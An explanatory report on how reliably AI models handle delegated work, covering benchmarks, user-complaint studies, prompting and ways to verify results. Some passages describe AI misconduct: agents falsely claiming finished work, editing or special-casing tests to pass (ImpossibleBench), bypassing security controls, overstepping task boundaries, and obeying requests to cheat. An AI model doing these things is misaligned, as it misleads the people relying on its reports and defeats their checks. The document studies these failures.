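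This is partly because the models mostly did not use the tools in the way that would have helped. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and wrote out the rest of the files by hand, as before. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45%. Using tools also meant reading two to five times as much text. The researchers had also excluded edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the test gave tools less of an advantage than some office work would.

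Document length mattered more. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of about 10,000 tokens. After the first round trip, the difference was only seven points.

Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of all four OpenAI models tested by 3 to 8 points. For GPT-5.4, the gain was 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten, so a short test would again have missed most of the effect.

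To follow the obvious advice of giving a model short documents and leaving out anything it does not need, someone has to know what can be left out. If an officer had tidied the charity's workbook by removing the sheet on pension contributions, the model's work would have been easier, but its answer would have been wrong.

### A stress test with a basic harness

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' response to discussion of their paper, describes DELEGATE-52 as a deliberate stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The harness was simplified, and the results do not measure production systems, which can reduce the damage through repeated verification and field-specific tools. The scores also do not cover whether users got what they wanted.

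These points are fair, and the paper had already called the harness basic. But the clarification doesn't measure how much those protections help, and Microsoft sells systems that rely on them. The main finding, about what happens without checks, still stands. Pasting a ledger into a chat window every month is much closer to the test than to using a purpose-built accounting system.

A better harness can make a large difference. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and the same model succeeded in all 10 after researchers improved the software. Ten attempts is a small number and standing bottles upright is different from bookkeeping, but a failure in a poor harness is weak evidence about what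 a model could do in a good one.

Better models make a difference too. GPT-4o scored 14.7 on DELEGATE-52, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. The paper's scores therefore reflect the models of early 2026, but the patterns it found (rare large errors, and effects that grow with the length of the work) are more likely to last.

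The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, gives an idea of the progress since then. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. According to Human Progress, the best agent at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up on DELEGATE-52, later reached about 4%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, roughly four times as high. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so not all of the gain came from the models. A client would still have reason to send back about five in six of Claude Fable 5's projects.

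### Grading the work as if an employee had done it

DELEGATE-52 tests whether a model preserves what is already in a document, but most delegated work also has to produce something new. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch's researchers graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

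In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

One of the errors is a particularly clear case of an unchecked result. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The calculations may have been correct, but a researcher who knew what the experiment was for would have suspected the set-up first.

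The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch's style, the result was too crowded to read easily, even though the model had plenty of examples to follow. But it made basic charts so well that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of model capabilities.

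Epoch's test is small and comes from one organisation. Its staff may not have written down everything they wanted, so some of the shortfall could come from models not being told the purpose of the work. But the broad result also appears elsewhere: leading models do much of a job and seldom all of it. *AA-Briefcase*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on projects that would take people weeks, using thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

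The number of requirements explains part of that low figure. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to repeated edits, and the remedy depends on which missed requirements the user can tolerate. A draft that meets 18 of 20 can save a lot of time if someone is going to revise it anyway, but the two it misses matter much more if it goes straight to the trustees.

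Published scores on professional tasks vary widely because of choices like this and differences in how hard the tasks are. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, and the best scored 12%. Both results are recent, and neither measures how reliable AI is at professional work in general. A user would do better to look for the test that most resembles the job, then check whether it gives credit for partly finished work.

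The strong Python results in DELEGATE-52 show that models can change code and change it back without losing anything, but not whether they can make the changes a business needs. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), agents worked on private code from real companies, on problems such as billing and tax calculation. The best combination of model and harness, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so that figure is rough, but it is far below the near-perfect Python scores.

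### What users complain about

These tests include only failures that their designers thought to look for. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from users' complaints instead. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They left out cases in which the agent wasn't able to do the work, such as when it couldn't solve a coding problem.

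The researchers identified 23 kinds of failure, partly by reading posts and partly by having a language model suggest kinds they had missed. GPT-5.1 then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. The researchers arranged the 23 kinds into seven groups, whose initials spell the list's name, MANDATE.

| Group | Share of instances | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
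| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports doing something it did not do |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It states a wrong answer with confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
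| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It makes a failing test "pass" by skipping it |

Misrepresentation is the group that matters most when nobody checks the work. In one post, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them had not changed. Until then, the user had only the agent's report to rely on. False reports of this kind made up 10.3% of all instances.

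Complaints about adherence fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months, while the share about termination and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which leave more room for wasted time and money. This is plausible, but the figures can't establish that agents broke fewer instructions per task, since the adherence share could fall just because other complaints increased.

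The posts also don't show how common any of the failures is. Two forums supplied more than half of them, and most of the users were programmers or hobbyists. People are also more likely to post about a spectacular failure than a dull one. GPT-5.1 missed about a third of the failures in a set of posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, although it was nearly always right about the ones it identified.

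### The worst failures may be the hardest to see

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents to find out how often people encounter these failures. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and visibility was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites. Participants rated failures as serious and hard to notice when an agent bypassed security controls, took consequential steps without asking, or gave false reports of what it had done. They rated flattering the user as less serious and easy to notice.

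Participants had experienced more kinds of failure than they could recall without prompting. Before seeing any scenarios, only half could describe a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading the scenarios, they collectively reported having experienced all 23. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had come across it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

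Only 14 to 17 people in the survey rated each kind of failure, and nearly half of all participants were software engineers. They judged how noticeable each failure would be from a written scenario, and the survey didn't test whether they would have caught it. They may also have rated a failure as serious partly because it sounded well hidden, which would produce some of the correlation even if hidden failures did no more harm.

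Asking people about failures that are hard to see can miss many of them, because nobody can report a failure they didn't notice. Only 1 of 14 participants reported an agent exposing private information, and 5 of 17 reported one bypassing a security control. The true figures could be the same or much higher. Participants who reported experiencing a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who did not. Mittal and colleagues attribute this partly to familiarity, but the participants who reported a failure were also, by definition, those who had noticed it.

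Other evidence suggests that failures become harder to notice as models improve. In DELEGATE-52, the Claude 4.6 models mostly altered content, while the weakest models dropped it. On *AA-Briefcase*, according to The Decoder, weaker models miss relevant files or return unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. The charity's summary got pensions wrong in this second way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

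Stronger models also fail less often, so users are not necessarily getting less for their effort than they used to. But users who judge reliability by the errors they happen to see will tend to overestimate it, and by more as the obvious errors disappear. After a failure, participants' most common long-term remedy was to change the instructions (36% of the measures they described). When an agent had misreported its work or cheated on a test, they more often resolved to check the output themselves.

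## What does a prompt have to say, and what can it not fix?

When a model fails at a task, it makes sense to change the prompt first, because that is the part of the process the user controls most directly. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so every sentence in the prompt makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. "Summarise this budget for Thursday's meeting" rules out a poem but still allows a balanced overview, a warning about cash flow or a page on whether the charity can fill its vacant post.

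If x is the prompt, y an output and z a purpose the user might have, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible purposes. Suppose that 2% of the people who send this request are about to decide on a vacancy, and nothing else in the prompt hints at it. A model that predicts such requests well gives the vacancy a weight of 2%, so it will almost always write something else, however skilled it is. One sentence about the vacancy raises that weight to nearly 100%. (The 2% is invented, and the model does not have to consider purposes one by one for the equation to hold.) Training on human preferences then tends to turn whatever suits most people into the model's default.

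### Models guess a good deal of what a prompt leaves out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how good these defaults are when models explain code, give travel advice and write product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 requirements from published prompts, brainstorming and models' mistakes, each considered important by at least one of three people. They wrote prompts that stated ten of them, and used scripts and judge models to check the outputs against all 20.

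Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced how often models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases, but requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather, in only 22.9%. The charity's rule that restricted grants don't count as income also applies only in certain situations.

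People are not very good at choosing what to state in a prompt. Models met about 65% of the requirements that came from developers' own prompts without being told to.

Relying on defaults is also risky, because they change when the model is updated. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across several updates, large drops in how often the model met a requirement were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state the requirement as when it did.

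Stating every requirement in a prompt can lead a model to miss a larger share of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met 98.7% of requirements on average when a prompt contained one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama met 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those the models met less often did not. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. It is still most important for a user to state the requirements that a stranger could not guess.

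### Details that arrive one message at a time

Most people send a rough request, look at the answer and add what they forgot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the result.

They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and split each instruction into pieces sent as separate messages. One instruction is about a boy making snowballs. The first message asks only how long it will take him to get ready for the fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so he gains only 12 an hour.

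Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording was not the main cause of the drop.

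Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers defined unreliability as the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction:

U = 90th percentile of scores − 10th percentile of scores

The gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, while scores in the good runs fell by only 16%. So the same conversation could go well one time and badly the next. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing facts with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause trouble in the two models tested this way.

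The set-up is artificial, since few users give one fact at a time. But the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the task needed, which real users often fail to do.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss in accuracy. On Python tasks, some lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspected that losses could be worse in real use, particularly when users change their minds.

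*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added such changes through a simulated user, who could reveal a detail, revise an earlier one or switch from a related task to the one that counted. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice in a conversation.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
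|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The apparent gain from revising details in the software tasks amounts to only two tasks out of 50. The pattern is clearer for the other kinds of task. Giving GPT-5.5 the details gradually lowered its performance slightly on maths and database queries but a lot on search, while changing the task lowered it most on maths and database queries.

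Tack and colleagues also asked an earlier model, GPT-5.1, to state what the user currently wanted at the end of each turn of the maths conversations. It was right at least 96% of the time after the user added or revised details, but only 82% after the user changed the task twice. This is close to a direct test of goal awareness, and the results suggest that some of the wrong answers came from working on the wrong request.

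Two other experiments had similar results. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes act on things the user has said but no longer wants. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while the user added requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it.

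Restating the requirements recovers part of what is lost when a user gives them gradually. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four of the tasks when the details arrived gradually, 76.6 when a final message repeated them all, and 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations about factual questions. Giving details gradually reduced scores by 17% when ten models answered from memory, and by 11.7% when they could also retrieve documents using everything the user had said so far. Repeating earlier messages nearly closed the gap, but only with some of the retrieval systems.

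The Decoder reports a better remedy from the researchers, in which the user asks the model to summarise all the requests so far and pastes the summary into a new conversation. This keeps the requirements and leaves out the model's earlier wrong answers. The user should read the summary before pasting it, since it may include a requirement they have dropped.

Developers may be able to fix much of the problem through training. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training that included holding back an answer during the early turns raised a small Llama model's accuracy on tasks revealed gradually from 44.7% to 71.7%.

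### Models seldom ask for what is missing

A colleague who received the charity's request might ask, "What are the trustees deciding?" Models can ask too, and many harnesses give them a tool for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models with such a tool worked on office tasks that lacked essential information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

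Newer models still often fail to ask for missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks about finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

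Asking for missing details helps when models do it well. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 detailed bug reports into vague ones. Six coding models worked from the vague reports and could question a simulated user who had the full version. The models hardly ever asked questions unless explicitly told to. When the prompt required them to ask, every model fixed more bugs, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full reports.

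Models often have trouble knowing when to ask for clarification. Only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%), could tell vague reports from complete ones with much accuracy, and changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent.

Two experiments show how much depends on this judgement. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents were explicitly told to clear up critical details with a simulated client before they started, and then had to build the software without further contact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task and left agents to decide when to ask. They kept only tasks that models could almost never complete without asking. The table shows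 the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test | Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Had full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 39.3 | 90.7 |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 17.3 | 86.0 |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 9.4 | 69.1 |
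| Trinh and colleagues, software | GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 1.3 | 67.3 |

Models that had to ask questions closed more than half of the gap, while models that had to decide for themselves whether to ask closed less than half of it on databases and very little of it on software. The comparison isn't fair, because the second test was stricter. Its simulated colleague replied "irrelevant question" unless the model asked about one of the missing facts, and overlooking even one of them was enough to fail the task.

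The first test was also easier than real work because its simulated client always knew the complete requirements, while a real client may not have thought about them. Even so, the strongest of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, failed 33 of the 100 tasks. The agents also misunderstood some of the answers they got. When they had to explain requirements that the client had fully disclosed, they got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong.

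A user's prompt should specify when the model needs to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on whether to act, ask or refuse. They were 97.3% to 100% accurate when the prompt contained explicit rules, but made mistakes when the limits of their authority were ambiguous.

### Prompting techniques that have aged

Much advice on prompting comes from a time when models needed more help. Assigned roles seem to have less effect than they once did. The persona of a careful "Professor Smith" made models more truthful in 2022, but models trained on automatically graded tasks respond much less to personas. Promises of rewards have mixed effects, as the experiments on motivation showed.

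Asking a model to reason step by step helps less now that many models do so unasked. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from the prompt. In the 2025 experiment that gave models details gradually, the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their answers were a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning may help when the missing requirement is guessable. In the study by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did.

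Directions that once helped can become unnecessary. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, some models asked which files they needed to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired 60% of the faults when it got this information and 38% when it did not. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, repaired 67% with the information and 61% without it, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the file names than without them. The models chose when to ask, so the faults in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. But one would expect this pattern if newer models can find the files themselves.

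Worked examples can show a format that is hard to describe. But they don't convey everything, as Claude Fable 5.1's overcrowded graphic for Epoch AI showed.

Standing instruction files, which a tool loads at the start of each session, save the user from typing the same rules again. Because they load every time, it is worth keeping them free of rules the model doesn't need. Yang and colleagues tested a ready-made prompt for building websites that users of the coding tool Cursor had shared:

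| Version of the prompt | Length in tokens | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 431 | 44.1% |
| Shortened by a search for the most useful requirements | 121 | 47.4% |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's prompt optimiser | 1,158 | 50.4% |
| Rewritten using scores for each requirement | 654 | 53.5% |

Unlike the others, the best version of the prompt was rewritten by a program that had checked the outputs against a list of requirements. It was neither the longest nor the shortest version. On the study's three main tasks, OpenAI's optimiser, which rewrites a prompt without running it, at least doubled the prompt's length and changed the scores by two percentage points or less. A user can copy the better method manually by running the file on a few real jobs, noting which requirements the results miss, and removing any line that makes no difference when it is left out.

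Repeating the current request still helps recent models. When the task changed during a conversation, GPT-5.5 answered 65% of database questions correctly. This rose to 75% when each turn restated everything the user currently wanted, compared with 80% when the whole request came in one message. A generic reminder to reread the conversation also helped. But the researchers took the restatements from their own record of what the user wanted, and in ordinary use somebody has to write them.

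### Rewriting a vague request

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, recommends six parts for the goal of a long task: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, constraints, boundaries on what the agent may use, a way to choose the next step, and a condition for stopping when blocked. The same parts work for an ordinary prompt. They might look like this in the charity's request.

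| Part | What the officer writes | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Write one page that lets the trustees decide on Thursday whether we can afford to fill the vacant post. | Unstated purpose |
| Evidence | Show how you calculated the yearly cost, and give the sheet and cell for every figure. | Unchecked results |
| Constraints | Don't count restricted grants as income. | Unstated purpose |
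| Boundaries | Read every sheet in the workbook. Use no other sources, and don't change the workbook. | Incomplete effort |
| Next step | When you have a total, look for staff costs it leaves out. If you find any, add them and look again. | Incomplete effort |
| When to stop | Stop when every figure matches the workbook. If you need a figure that isn't there, ask me and don't estimate it. | Incomplete effort and unchecked results |

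The first row matters most, because the vacancy was the only thing no model could have found in the workbook. The fourth and fifth would probably have caught the problem with the pension contributions. The evidence row lets the officer check a figure in seconds, but the officer still has to check it, because the model can cite the wrong cell.

OpenAI's guide supports its advice with examples rather than a controlled comparison. Some of this advice fits the experimental evidence well. The outcome and constraints supply facts that the model can't guess, and the stopping condition is an explicit rule about when to ask. But the six parts also make the prompt longer, and the guide advises against using a goal for a one-line edit or a simple question.

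Nobody can write down every missing detail in advance, because some gaps appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task and ask questions without opening the database, it uncovered 11% of the missing facts, compared with 61% when it had access to the database. An officer who has never noticed the pension sheet can't mention it in the prompt. An instruction to stop and ask is therefore more useful than another ten lines of detail, provided somebody is there to answer.

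No wording can make a prompt persist. Codex stores a goal and keeps working towards it (a later section describes the loop), but the goal belongs to a single conversation thread, so the rule about restricted grants would not apply in a new thread next month.

### Vague goals and dishonest work

In the cases so far, the user left the purpose vague by accident, but people can also do it because it suits them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first two, participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

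Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. When they had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose a set of example reports to train it on, about half were. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were.

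Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that people find it morally harder to lie explicitly. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly deny asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. These experiments did not involve language models, and few real systems have such a dial. But a finance officer who tells a model to "make the figures look as strong as possible" could also deny wanting a lie, because they never asked for a false number.

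In a third set of experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines for more of it than they asked of humans. A second game let participants under-report their income to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

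The researchers then tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. Most of the warnings reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. This is inconvenient for developers, who would rather write one general rule in the system prompt than a separate ban for every task.

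The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now several generations old, so their compliance rates are little evidence about current models. GPT-4, the oldest, was the easiest to dissuade, so newer models were not automatically better even then. The near-perfect rule-following in *DelegationBench* doesn't show that a prohibition on cheating would work as well. A rule about when to ask permission helps a user who wants the work done properly, whereas a prohibition on cheating has to override what the user has just requested, and the prohibition and the request are both only text in the same context. A charity that wants to prevent false expense claims would be unwise to rely on a sentence in the system prompt.

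## How can the result be checked, and when is checking worth its cost?

A prompt can forbid false expense claims, but finding one requires comparing the claim with the receipt, which takes a minute. Other checks take almost as long as doing the work. For anyone deciding what to delegate, the time needed to check the result matters as much as the model's skill.

Computer-checked mathematics is the extreme case of work that is hard to produce but easy to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof took about six weeks to develop, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, and two outside groups confirmed it the day after the announcement. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail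 of math problems* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of code, which nobody had to read because a program could check every step. By contrast, Anthropic notes that mathematicians spent months in the 1990s checking Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by hand.

The charity's budget page is closer to ordinary work. Recomputing the total takes seconds, but finding out whether the page leaves out a cost means reading every sheet in the workbook, which is most of the work the finance officer wanted to hand over. Checking something that is on the page usually takes far less work than checking that nothing is missing. No one will know until Thursday whether the page lets the trustees reach a decision.

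The strongest checks are those that depend least on trusting the model.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models very well, because if a model writes nonsense, the proof assistant rejects it and the model has to try again. The model's effort and its grasp of the purpose affect how soon it finds a proof, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

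Programmers can use the same method to prove that software behaves in a certain way, but it used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

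The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find inputs that crash it. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into precise specifications, then proved that 239 entry points (places where other software can call a library) would not crash under stated conditions. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checked every proof.

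Unlike a fuzz test, which checks only the inputs it runs, these proofs cover every possible input up to a set size. One of the bugs Claude found was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed it for years.

The guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. In this project, it applied to single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips in a simulated Linux environment. A library proved not to crash can still return a wrong answer. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that a proof establishes exactly the property stated, which may differ from the one intended.

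The file-compression program lean-zip shows how much can depend on the statement. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is, in simpler notation,

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x smaller than 1 gigabyte

This guarantees that no file will come back damaged. But a compressor that did nothing would also satisfy the theorem, since leaving x unchanged twice gives x. Anyone who wants smaller files has to state that requirement separately.

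kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes setting a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. After about 106 million test runs, it had found no memory faults in the proved code. It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data crashed it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and every proof takes for granted. The proof assistant's own checking code can also have faults. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem.

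In mathematics, stating a claim is usually easier than proving it. People still had to confirm that Alpöge's code stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, but the hypothesis is short and well known. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so somebody has to write one before the proving can begin. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. The charity could in principle have a proof that its total includes every staff cost, but only after somebody had defined "staff cost". If an officer left pensions out of the definition, the proof would be valid but the total would be wrong.

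A valid proof also does not give anyone an understanding of the result. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer had accepted the Riemann proof but that he did not understand it yet. Not understanding the result may be acceptable for a compression program, but trustees who have to defend a decision to their donors need the reasons as well.

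### Tests that run

An executable test runs the work on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test for a tax calculator might enter an income of £30,000 and check that the program returns the right amount of tax. Such tests take seconds to repeat, so an agent can run them after every change, but they can miss errors in cases that nobody thought of.

They are also weak against some kinds of error. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Such a program may run smoothly but return the wrong value. Fuzz testing with help from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found none of the 21. When the researchers told the model which rule each program broke, it found one.

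An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, as some of the Reddit users complained. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass was cheating. GPT-5 passed more than half of the impossible tasks based on real software repairs. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests from the agent almost eliminated the cheating.

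GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its rate of cheating is a poor guide to newer models. The advice to keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them still makes sense. An agent can pass a visible test either by writing working code or by cheating, but if it passes a hidden test, the code probably works.

### Comparing the work with a source

Much office work can be checked against a source even when there is no test to run. The officer can look up each figure in the workbook, and an editor can open the report that a summary cites. Software made the same kind of check in the DELEGATE-52 experiments by comparing edited documents with the originals. The check should use the source itself rather than the model's description of it.

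Suppose the budget page has 40 figures and the officer checks ten at random. If one figure is wrong, the officer has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 70%. Sampling is therefore more likely to reveal generally careless work than a single bad error, and single bad errors caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. If the sheet and cell are listed beside every figure, the officer has time to check all 40.

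Even a complete comparison can miss a lot. The workbook itself may be wrong or out of date. A figure can match its cell and still be the wrong one to use, as when the page includes restricted grants in income. Checking each figure on the page against the workbook also won't reveal costs that the page leaves out. To find those, the officer has to work from the workbook to the page, which takes longer.

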